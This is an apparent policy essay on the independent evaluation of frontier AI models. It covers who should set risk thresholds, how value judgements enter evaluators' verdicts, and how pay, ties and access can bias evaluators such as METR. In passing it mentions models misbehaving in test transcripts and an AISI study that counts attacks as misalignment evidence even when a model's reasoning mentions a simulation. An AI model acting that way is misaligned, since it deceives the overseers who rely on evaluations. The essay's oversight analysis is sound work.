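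The figures closely resemble those in the Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act, although both acts count serious injuries as well as deaths. California's 2025 law on frontier AI already used similar figures, so the resemblance does not show that Anthropic wrote the public's criteria. The wording still matters a great deal to a developer. A requirement that the risk be imminent could exclude a danger that evaluators expect from next year's model. The definitions in the Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act also count only harm from a single incident. Ten separate cyberattacks that each caused $900 million of damage would therefore all fall short of the damage test, despite costing $9 billion in total. Lawmakers could have good reasons for accepting such limits, but they should be able to give those reasons without relying on the regulated company's explanation.

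### Slow rules, capture and thin expertise

Legislation moves more slowly than AI. Illinois passed its law in 2026 for audits that begin in 2028, and tests can become outdated in less time than that. Fathom replies that the FRONTIER Act sets one public standard but lets competing IVOs use and improve their own test methods. The Under Secretary would review the minimum requirements for frameworks every year, and could revoke the licence of an IVO whose methods had become obsolete.

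This is a good answer for test methods but not for numbers in the statute. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Under Secretary may raise that figure but not lower it. As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same ability with less computing power. A dangerous model could then fall below the threshold, and only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

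Industry can also capture rules set by public bodies. California's working groups on IVO criteria must include engineers from competing AI companies, along with safety experts. Kalkar and colleagues warn that the few qualified evaluators often share social circles and ideas about risk with developers' staff. They also criticise a "voluntary accord", backed by leading developers and the Trump administration, for endorsing self-regulation. The Washington Examiner reports that the audits in the June draft also drew open objections from industry.

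Defenders of public criteria can reply that developers have even more influence when they write the criteria themselves. Lawmakers also leave a public record, so anyone can see that California considered a standards commission and then dropped it, and can ask a senator why. The FRONTIER Act would also have the head of Congress's audit office report to Congress each year on whether IVOs remained independent of the AI industry. This publicity makes capture easier to notice, though it doesn't stop it.

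The objection about expertise is harder to answer. Officials who do not understand the tests may set criteria that are useless or impossible to meet. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that under the FRONTIER Act private specialists would do the assessments. The Department of Commerce would set the licensing criteria and intervene only over an imminent catastrophic risk. But licensing takes expertise too. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find every element of an IVO's plan adequate, under rules that the office would have had only 180 days to write. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* raises this problem in its title. The bill allows expert panels to advise on particular risks, which would help if some of their members came from outside the companies and evaluators under review.

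Kalkar and colleagues propose starting with what officials can already check, such as an IVO's qualifications, technical expertise and controls on conflicts of interest. Requirements to use particular methods would follow as researchers validated them. Where no reliable method existed, the IVO would have to disclose that, and could legitimately reach a verdict of "insufficient evidence". This would let a legislature act before the science is settled, but the legislature would still have to decide whether developers could go ahead by default after such a verdict. Letting them go ahead would give them a reason to prefer weak tests, while making them wait could keep a useful model from the public.

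## Whether evidence can be appraised without deciding how much risk to accept

Letting lawmakers set the limit on risk while evaluators judge the evidence assumes that the two jobs are separate. They are separate when a bank checks a laptop's software, because the software either matches the publisher's value or doesn't. But an appraiser who reports that an AI model cannot help anyone make a weapon might be wrong, and has to decide how sure to be before reporting it. If that decision depends on how much harm a mistake would do, the appraiser has already made a judgment about acceptable risk.

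### How sure an appraiser needs to be

Philosophers of science had this argument in the 1950s, using examples from quality control. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, reasoned as follows:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
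3. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be.
4. The seriousness of a mistake is an ethical matter, so scientists make ethical judgements as part of their work.

In Rudner's example, the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient calls for much stronger evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, credits Carl Hempel with the usual name for this problem, "inductive risk", which means the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

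Statistical methods do not remove the need to decide how much risk to accept, because someone still has to choose the confidence level. About 300 runs without misbehaviour rule out a misbehaviour rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, but 99% confidence requires 459.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) agreed that accepting a hypothesis involves values, and concluded that scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses. Suppose that tests on a sample make it probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The probability might be high enough for a vet to vaccinate a pet monkey but too low for a doctor to vaccinate a child. Whether the scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis, the decision will be wrong for one of them. Always applying the doctor's standard would be too strict for every less serious use. Jeffrey's solution is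 for the scientist to give both of them the same probability and let each decide whether to vaccinate.

Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that it is the right probability, so the same problem returns. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his own view. Evaluators face this problem in practice because somebody has to choose the number that goes in the report.

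### One probability, two decisions

Some invented numbers show what Jeffrey's proposal gains. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, C_miss the loss from releasing a dangerous model and C_delay the loss from holding back a safe one. For simplicity, suppose that the other two outcomes cost nothing. Releasing the model then has an expected loss of p × C_miss, and delaying it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C_delay. Jeffrey uses the standard rule that a rational person picks the option with the better expected result. Under that rule, release is better when

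p < C_delay / (C_delay + C_miss).

Suppose an appraiser puts p at 2%, and two parties have to act on that estimate. A company is deciding whether to release the model to its own staff on an isolated network, and a government is deciding whether to allow the model's release to the public. Each party's loss from delay is 1.

| | Company, isolated network | Government, public release |
|---|---|---|
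| Loss from a missed danger | 20 | 1,000 |
| Threshold for release | 1/21, about 4.8% | 1/1,001, about 0.1% |
| Expected loss from release at 2% | 0.4 | 20 |
| Expected loss from delay at 2% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Better choice | Release | Delay |

The two parties decide differently on the same evidence, and neither has misread it.

If the appraiser reports only "pass" or "fail", it has to pick a limit, and so makes a decision on somebody else's behalf. Whatever the limit, the government, the company or both will lose out. Suppose every model below 4.8% passes. Models at 0.05% and 4% then get the same verdict, although the government should allow the first and hold back the second. If the appraiser lowers the limit to 0.1% to suit the government, a model at 2% fails, and a company that follows the verdict raises its expected loss from 0.4 to 0.98.

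Each party can use a reported probability to make its own decision, and can use it again if its circumstances change. If the company later connects its network to the internet, its loss from a missed danger might rise to 100, which would lower its threshold to 1/101, or about 1%. If the 2% estimate still holds, the company can see without a new appraisal that it should withdraw the model.

Readers also need to know what kind of estimate the 2% is. Jackson and colleagues explain that many current methods of modelling AI risk cover only some of the ways harm could happen, so their results may be lower bounds. A lower bound may be good enough for deciding which safeguard to improve first, but enforcing a limit may require conservative assumptions and an upper bound. If 2% is only a lower bound, the company cannot tell whether to release the model, because the true figure could be above 4.8%.

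### Values that enter before the verdict

Jeffrey's division of labour works only if the probability itself does not depend on value judgements. Douglas argues that it often does, because scientists risk error when they choose a method, classify data and interpret results, as well as when they accept a conclusion.

Her main example is a study published in 1978, in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years. Pathologists later re-examined the same slides of the female rats' livers and counted different numbers of tumours. In 1990, a contractor brought together seven pathologists at the paper industry's request. They could not readily agree on how to classify the growths, so they settled the matter by majority vote. The state of Maine relaxed its regulation of dioxin after that count. Treating every borderline growth as harmless will make dioxin look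 safer than it is, which endangers the public, while treating them all as cancer will make it look more dangerous than it is, which imposes needless costs on industry. Officials who see only the totals cannot tell how the pathologists handled the borderline slides, so they cannot apply their own view of which mistake is worse.

Ambiguous transcripts raise the same difficulty for AI evaluators. Suppose a model clearly misbehaved in five of 1,000 transcripts and may have misbehaved in another 25. The measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.5% or 3%, depending on whether the appraiser counts the doubtful ones. In the AISI study of Mythos 5, an attack counts as evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Using this rule means accepting more false alarms to miss fewer real problems.

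Blinding, or hiding from the graders which group a sample came from, would be of limited help. The pathologists could recognise rats on the higher doses from other damage to their livers, and most of the borderline growths were in those rats. When two groups are compared, blinding can at least spread the errors evenly between them. But an appraiser of an AI model often needs the rate itself, which depends on how the graders treat doubtful cases even if they don't know which model they are grading.

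The amount of testing needed also depends on the losses at stake. Suppose a further test gives a clean result for 95% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones. If the probability of danger starts at 2%, one clean result lowers it to about 0.2%, and a second, independent one lowers it to about 0.02%. The government needs both results to get below its threshold of 0.1%. The company was below its own threshold before either test, although a bad result could still change its mind. An evaluator who stops after one clean result has tested enough for the company but not for the government.

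Elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do, has no natural stopping point either, because there is nearly always another technique to try. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. Evaluators stop when they think the remaining chance of a hidden ability is small enough, and how small it has to be depends on the harm that ability could cause.

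Even the choice of test makes one kind of mistake more likely than another. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model which succeeds is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer questions about biology without being able to help a beginner make a weapon. Such a test raises false alarms but misses few dangerous models, provided that any dangerous model would succeed at it. Righetti recommends developing tests that would unambiguously persuade policymakers and the public that a risk justifies a step such as pausing development. Tests that demanding would raise fewer false alarms, but a model could become dangerous well before it succeeded at one. This trade-off is a good reason to design an evaluation around the decision it will inform, as *What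 Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) proposes.

Interpreting data adds assumptions that the data may be unable to settle. Toxicologists disagreed about whether dioxin had a safe dose, below which it caused no cancer. The Dow study had only about 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect a rise of one percentage point in the cancer rate, so its results were compatible with either view. Countries that assumed a safe dose set limits about 100 times higher than those that did not, such as the United States.

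Changing an assumption can change an estimate of AI risk just as much. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models treat the steps of an attack as independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being good enough at each. The chance that it is good enough at both is 1% if the two abilities are independent and 10% if they always occur together. If the model is dangerous only when it has both abilities, the company in the example would release it under the first assumption and delay it under the second.

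*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) treats any description or measurement of risk as dependent on the circumstances in which it was produced. This does not allow appraisers to report whatever they like. Douglas argues that wanting a claim to be true is still no reason to believe it. In her account, values help scientists decide which mistakes to guard against, but matter little when a mistake is very unlikely or would affect nobody outside the research.

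### How far careful reporting can help

Later defenders of value-free science have improved on Jeffrey's reply by pointing out that appraisers don't have to report a single number or commit to a single method. Appraisers can repeat the analysis under different assumptions and report every result, or weaken a claim until nobody could reasonably doubt it. For example, an appraiser who is unsure whether a model has an ability may still be certain that the tests did not rule it out. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, similarly advises scientists to give a full probability distribution when they understand a process well, and to say so when they understand it poorly.

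In the example, a range of 0.5% to 4% would be enough for both parties, because all of it lies below the company's threshold and above the government's. The appraiser of the ambiguous transcripts could report 0.5% without the doubtful cases and 3% with them. The appraiser would not have to decide which mistake was worse in either case. A range of 1% to 10% would be less helpful to the company. The company would have to choose between acting on the middle of the range and preparing for the worst, but that choice should be the company's.

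Critics reply that somebody still has to judge whether the statement of uncertainty is accurate enough and which assumptions are worth varying. A report can also hedge so much that it is certain to be correct but useless, for example by putting the probability of danger between 0 and 100%.

Relying parties may also want the answer in a fixed form. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly by generalising his assumption about the form in which they must communicate their results. On the scale that Voit and colleagues propose for devices, for instance, an appraiser would need some view of what was at stake to decide whether a 2% chance of danger counted as "affirming" or "warning".

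*Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023) argues that scientists and policymakers pretend that only the political side has to consider consequences. It adds that an expert can nearly always make a reasonable case for a different method or more data, so a party with money and an interest in the outcome can usually find an expert to make that case. A report with many hedges would give such a party plenty to cite in support.

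Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, proposes that advisers state social values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and work out different policies for different goals. An AI appraiser could do this by reporting a break-even ratio. At a 2% probability of danger, release is better if a missed danger would cost less than

(1 − 0.02) / 0.02 = 49

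times as much as an unnecessary delay. The appraiser supplies the 49, and the relying party decides whether the real ratio is higher or lower.

Brown notes that most specialists reject the ideal of value-free science, although the question is not completely settled. Evaluators can follow much of this advice without waiting for an answer. Rudner also wanted scientists to state precisely which value judgements they had made and which others they might have made. A report that shows its results under several assumptions does much of this.

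### Risk assessment and risk management in public policy

American regulators of chemicals and food faced similar questions in the early 1980s. Critics had challenged their decisions on saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde and many other substances, and Congress provided for a study of how to make the underlying science more reliable and objective. The National Research Council published the study in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, which regulators know as the Red Book. It distinguished risk assessment, the scientific work of estimating a risk, from risk management, deciding what to do about it.

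The Red Book did not call for separate institutions to do the two jobs. The committee reviewed agencies with different administrative arrangements and recommended no radical changes to them. It considered the basic problem to be incomplete data, which moving the assessors to a different organisation would not fix. It did propose a Board on Risk Assessment Methods, which could have given agencies a common source of advice on how to assess risks. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, says in its history of risk assessment that it built the report's principles into its practice.

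A later American report, the National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996), paid more attention to the values inside the assessment. It described explaining a risk to decision-makers as involving "complex, value-laden judgments". It recommended combining analysis with deliberation at each step, with experts, officials and the people affected discussing which questions to study, which assumptions to use where data ran out and how far to rely on the results. Although affected people could help choose assumptions, the National Academies wanted to protect the analysis from political pressure to bias its findings.

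Such discussion takes time, so an AI evaluator could hardly hold a public meeting about every doubtful transcript. For routine decisions, the National Academies accepted a single procedure that people had discussed in advance and would review from time to time. A rule for counting doubtful transcripts could work this way.

The European Union assigned risk assessment and risk management to separate institutions when it founded the European Food Safety Authority in 2002, after the crisis over BSE (mad cow disease) had damaged public confidence in food regulation. The authority assesses risks and gives scientific advice, while the European Commission, the European Parliament and the member states manage the risks, for instance by deciding whether to allow a product. The authority's scientists therefore don't have to defend a ban or an approval as their own decision, but they still face inductive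 risk because they have to interpret ambiguous studies.

These cases support keeping the two questions separate, but they don't show that this always requires two organisations. The Red Book's point about incomplete data also applies to AI, because a new appraiser with the same weak tests would face the same uncertainty.

### Which criteria need a mandate

Appraisers can settle many criteria on technical grounds, such as how to check that a set of logs is complete or that a scoring program works. Each of the harder criteria has a technical part and a part that depends on how much harm people are willing to risk.

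| Criterion | What the appraiser can settle | What needs a mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Test effort | How many runs it takes to rule out a given rate of misbehaviour | Which rate to rule out, and with how much confidence |
| Elicitation | Which techniques draw out the most ability | How skilled and well funded an attacker to assume |
| Ambiguous transcripts | How many there are, and the rate with and without them | How to count them if the verdict has to be a single grade |
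| Gaps in the data | What follows from each plausible assumption | Which assumption to use by default |
| Threshold | The probability of danger, with its range | How much worse a missed danger is than a delay |

A party that bears all the losses from its own decision can fill in the right-hand column for itself. The company with the isolated network needs nobody's permission to accept a 2% risk of losing its own money. But suppose that a developer would bear only 20 of a total loss of 1,000 from a public release. It could honestly apply the formula to its own losses and get a threshold of 4.8%, whereas counting everyone's losses would give 0.1%. Better tests would not close that gap, because it would remain even if the developer and the public agreed completely about the evidence. Somebody with a mandate from the people at risk has to set the ratio.

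Public bodies already set limits of this kind. Douglas wrote in 2000 that the acceptable lifetime cancer risk in the United States from chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA was one in a million. A toxicologist can work to that figure without deciding how much a life is worth. For AI, a legislature could set a probability or a ratio of losses, and an appraiser could then work out how much testing the limit required.

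No legislature will foresee every doubtful case, so an appraiser may find a kind of behaviour that the rules do not mention. The appraiser can then report the verdict under each reading of the rules and ask the owner of the criteria to choose between them. If the owner cannot answer before the release date, the appraiser or the developer will make the choice instead.

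## Whether pay, ties and access bias an appraiser's verdict

Every appraiser has to decide some doubtful cases, and one who depends on the developer may decide them in the developer's favour. There is little evidence on how often AI evaluators do this. The evidence from older industries is better because researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements, or one payment system with another.

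### Factory auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that are likely to pollute heavily have to hire and pay a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They left 240 plants under the old system and moved 233, chosen at random, to a new one with four parts:

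1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000, which for most of them was less than a proper audit would have cost.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

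Many reports under the old system were false. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, including 73% of all plants in a narrow band just below it, but repeat readings found 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk from an honest report.

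Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Under the new one, they were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit. The bias therefore came largely from the arrangement rather than from a few dishonest firms. An evaluator's good character is a weaker safeguard than it seems if the same firms report differently when someone else assigns, pays and checks them.

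Duflo and colleagues could not say for certain which part of the new system made reporting more accurate, because every plant under it got all the parts. The best clue is that reported pollution under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. That timing was not randomized, so another change could have contributed. There is also tentative evidence that the repeat visits helped, since auditors at plants under the old system reported more accurately after one of their clients had received such a visit. Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation, because a firm that worked under both systems had the extra income whichever system it was auditing under.

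The researchers expected the parts to depend on each other. A central fund without random assignment would still let a plant shop for a lenient auditor. Without repeat checks, a plant could easily undo the effect of a higher fee with a side payment to the auditor, which is easier to arrange when the plant chooses its own auditor. Under the old system, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, and a firm caught filing false reports could lose its certificate. These safeguards did not prevent the false readings, perhaps because the regulator thought the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them.

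How much of this applies to AI depends on what is being checked. A second auditor can measure the same factory chimney, but nobody can check an estimate of the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe by measuring it again. Repeat checks would work well on narrower questions, such as whether an evaluator scored a set of transcripts correctly. AI has an advantage here, because a second team can grade exactly the same transcripts, whereas a factory's emissions may change in the ten days or so between visits. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year, while an AI developer may have only a handful of qualified evaluators to choose from, and they have only a handful of developers to evaluate.

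### Credit ratings and drug trials

Credit-rating agencies resemble AI evaluators more closely. There are few of them, they make expert judgements about events that may never happen, and their mistakes can take years to show. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings until 1974, when it began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier, as Jiang and colleagues note in a summary of their study. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's ratings before and after its switch with Moody's ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower while only Moody's charged issuers, but they rose once S&P did too, and the difference disappeared.

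The rise occurred only among bonds for which S&P could expect higher fees or whose credit quality was lower. That pattern is hard to explain if S&P had become more optimistic about bonds in general. But the comparison does not show which ratings were more accurate, since S&P may have been too harsh when investors were paying.

Changing who pays can also replace one conflict with another. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Investors whose capital requirements depend on ratings have a reason to want generous ratings for such bonds. An AI evaluator paid by insurers or corporate customers might similarly lean toward the verdicts those clients prefer.

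Ownership and familiarity seem to matter as well. Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together held about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015) found in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P did to bonds from companies in which these shareholders had important investments. The gap was wider for larger and longer-held investments. Mählmann (2011) found in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* that companies with longer relationships with an agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies but did not default less often. The benefit was larger for companies with more reason to manipulate or pressure the agency. Investors apparently noticed, because they paid less for those companies' bonds than the ratings implied.

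The largest body of evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine, though most of it is observational. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) covered 75 papers that compared drug and device studies with different sponsors. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report favourable efficacy results and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. If 50 of every 100 independent studies had favourable efficacy results, about 64 of every 100 industry-sponsored studies would.

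Part of this difference may be innocent, since companies prefer to pay for trials of products they expect to work. But the industry studies did no worse on the usual checks of method, and better on blinding, while their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. A sponsor can follow every rule of good procedure and still influence a study through the choice of comparison, dose or outcome, and through how it describes the findings. A checklist of sound methods could therefore miss much of the bias in AI evaluation.

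### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum tries to deal with such conflicts through AEF-1, its standard for third-party evaluations, which consists of operating conditions and a checklist for evaluators to complete. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the Forum published AEF-1 on 4 December 2025, and Transluce founded and chairs the Forum.

Section 2.2 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires evaluators to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator. The checklist covers whether staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". The AI Evaluator Forum went further in its September 2026 letter on embedded evaluators, writing that developers should not own or govern those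 evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that no payment or other reward should depend on the findings.

The September rule on payment addresses the crudest form of bias, but Gujarat's plants could influence auditors without writing a result into the contract, because they chose whom to hire the next year. An evaluator on a fixed fee can still be swayed by the hope of another contract.

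Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, looks for gaps in the standard. The standard's question about simultaneous work would not reveal that an evaluator left the developer last month, has just finished consulting for it, or is waiting for a job offer from it. Scientific journals commonly ask about the recent past as well, and *PNAS* counts interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman notes that METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, credits someone who had recently left OpenAI, a fact missing from the report's AEF-1 checklist.

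Section 2.2 also applies only to the developer under evaluation, so a rival could control the evaluator without breaking it. Anthropic invested in the interpretability company Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue the assessment. Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Conflicts of interest do not always produce lenient verdicts, and a bias in this case could run against OpenAI.

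*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that pay for self-described independent evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. AEF-1 does not require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies. The study of Moody's gives some reason to care about those stakes, because the shareholders favoured by the ratings did not issue the bonds themselves. But those shareholders owned part of the agency, whereas donors do not own the evaluators they fund, and nothing in Bak-Coleman's network of connections shows that a donor changed a verdict. The evidence shows an opportunity for bias, which is a good reason to require disclosure but a weak reason to dismiss a particular report.

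The criticism that AEF-1 has no way to deal with evaluators' hope of future access is the most serious, because better disclosure would not solve the problem. Every evaluator that works inside a developer hopes to be invited back, so they would all give the same answer on a disclosure form.

The standard is slightly stronger than the checklist alone suggests, because the general duty in section 2.4 to disclose relevant conflicts could cover a job offer or a recent job even where the checklist has no question about it. But evaluators must decide for themselves what is relevant, and those most affected by a conflict may be the least likely to see it.

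### METR's ties to the companies it reviews

Critics discuss METR more than any other evaluator, partly because it discloses so much. METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, as it explains in a note on independence (METR, 2026). It drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. In the October misalignment review, Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes to wording and clarity after feedback from Anthropic but did not change their conclusions.

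METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and praises METR's candour, but answers the title's question "No". An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks the same standard would probably require METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not take away.

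One evaluator on METR's Independent Assessment of AI research at Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. Bak-Coleman found this in METR's disclosures, where METR had also answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Both statements can be true. Readers who saw the disclosure could discount the assessment, but the evaluator still had a reason to please a possible employer.

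Under METR's conflict policy, staff are to test such cases by writing down the full details of a potential conflict and asking whether, if METR published them, "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR [would] have materially less trust" in the assessment. The test is sensible but has an obvious flaw, because people affiliated with METR apply it. Someone from outside could apply it instead with little effort.

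METR's published verdicts offer some evidence about whether these ties bias it. In May, METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in its review. Its October review was harsher, and Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards. An evaluator that feared losing access would probably have been gentler. But METR agreed with Anthropic in both reviews that the risk was low, so Anthropic has not yet had to decide whether to invite back an evaluator that publicly called its models too dangerous to use.

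Defenders of evaluators with ties can argue that excluding them all would leave too few experts. Many of the people who understand how companies train frontier models learned it by working at one, or alongside people who did, and continuous assessment of four developers could take around 70 evaluators. This is a good argument against banning former employees, but it does not justify incomplete disclosure, since full disclosure removes no evaluators, or using an evaluator who is in job talks, since a colleague could step in.

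Bak-Coleman cites the rules of two American heart associations, which let a guideline panel member with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. An AI evaluator could take a similar middle course by letting a former employee of the developer explain its systems and help design tests, while colleagues without such ties settle the doubtful cases and sign the verdict. Evaluators could also agree not to join a developer for a set period after assessing it.

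### Commercial evaluators

After committing to embedded evaluators in September, Anthropic also partnered with a much larger firm, the consultancy Accenture, to create a full-service evaluation practice, as Kalkar and colleagues report. Accenture could hire on a scale that METR cannot, which would help with one of Gyges's objections. No AI developer is likely to provide most of Accenture's income, and its staff probably have fewer personal ties to AI safety researchers.

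However, Accenture also earns money by helping companies adopt AI, including Anthropic's models. A finding that Claude was unsafe could reduce Accenture's consulting sales and annoy a business partner. The Forum's September letter would rule out an embedded evaluator with other significant business of this kind. American law already restricts which other services accountants and rating agencies can sell to companies they assess, as Duflo and colleagues note. A similar rule for AI would make a consultancy choose, for each developer, between evaluating its models and profiting from their sale.

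Accredited assessors who sell no consulting would avoid this conflict, but they would still want repeat business. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticizes the White House's agreement with AI companies and asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter demands for accreditation, but the point is still sound. Gujarat's auditors had certificates too, but nobody regularly checked their work.

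### Which remedies would work with few developers

A simple model helps to compare the remedies. Suppose that an unfavourable verdict raises the chance of losing a developer's future work by d, and that this work is worth V to the evaluator. Suppose also that someone would discover a softened verdict with probability c, and that discovery would cost the evaluator R. An evaluator who thought only of its own interests would soften the verdict if

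d × V > c × R.

With d at 20%, V at $2 million, c at 5% and R at $5 million, the left side is $400,000 and the right side is $250,000, so softening pays. Repeat checks that raised c to 20% would bring the right side to $1 million. If somebody else assigned the evaluators, d might fall to 2%, which would bring the left side to $40,000. Either change alone would make softening unprofitable. The figures are invented, and the model leaves out friendship and shared beliefs, which can bias an evaluator who has nothing to gain.

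V includes access as well as money. An evaluator like METR, which takes no fee, still needs access to do its work, attract staff and raise donations. Paying it from a common fund would not change this as long as the developer could choose who gets access.

| Remedy | What it changes | Evidence from other fields | Difficulty in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on holding equity | The evaluator's stake in the developer's success | Moody's favoured companies in which its large shareholders had invested | Stakes held by donors or relatives may remain |
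| Cap on revenue from one client | Dependence on that client | Indirect: S&P's ratings rose where it expected higher fees | There are few large developers to share the work |
| Pooled fund | Who pays | Part of the Gujarat package | Developers may still control access |
| Random assignment | Who chooses the evaluator | Part of the Gujarat package | Few evaluators are qualified and free of conflicts |
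| Rotation | How long a relationship lasts | Longer relationships went with better ratings, but Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports | New evaluators have to learn complex systems |
| Repeat checks | The chance of discovering a biased verdict | Part of the Gujarat package, with some separate evidence | A second team needs the same access |

If no client could provide more than 15% of an evaluator's income, the evaluator would need at least seven clients. An evaluator that specialised in the most advanced models might not find that many, so it would have to take other kinds of work or rely on donors, whose own interests would then need attention.

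Random assignment has a similar limit, in that it helps less when few evaluators are eligible. Suppose five evaluators can do a particular assessment, but one has a recent employee of the developer on its team, another has a rival developer as a shareholder, and a third sells the developer other services. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would leave only two. The developer could then guess which one it will get, and each would know that it will soon assess the developer again. Random assignment would still stop the developer from dismissing a critic, which may be its main benefit.

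Kalkar and colleagues combine several of these remedies in a detailed plan. The law would make companies pay into a common fund in advance. A separately governed administrator would award each assessment to a qualified evaluator, either by rotation or by competition on quality before price. A committee with fixed terms and conflict-of-interest rules would oversee the awards. A company could object that the evaluator had a documented conflict or lacked a qualification, but could not pick a replacement. The administrator would pay the evaluator for completing agreed stages of the work and would not see the findings.

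The plan would forbid paying evaluators more for a favourable result or for finding more failures. Gujarat's bonus instead rewarded agreement with a second measurement, whether the first had been too high or too low. AI evaluation has no equally reliable measurement to compare with, and a bonus for matching a second evaluator's overall verdict could lead both evaluators to give the conventional answer. Rewarding accuracy only on questions whose answers can be checked would be safer. Kalkar and colleagues would also reserve part of the fund for replication and retesting, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use. That money would pay for something like Gujarat's repeat visits.

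Existing funds show why payment should be compulsory. Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals over content on Meta's platforms. Meta put $130 million into a trust to run the board for six years. The trust holds the board members' contracts, but the board still depends on Meta for further money. By contrast, US law requires companies to fund the board that oversees their auditors. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from the US government and the car industry, and separate committees choose and review its research.

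The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) similarly proposes one body to accredit and fund evaluators, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* uses Germany's TÜV inspection organisations, which began by inspecting steam boilers, as its model. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. A pooled fund could have this effect if developers still chose the evaluators and controlled their access, because the evaluators would look more independent without being much harder to influence.

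Assignment, guaranteed access and repeat checks therefore seem more important for AI than the source of the money. All three could begin before a complete new system exists. A developer could already let an outside committee choose its next evaluator and promise it access for several years, whatever the first report found.

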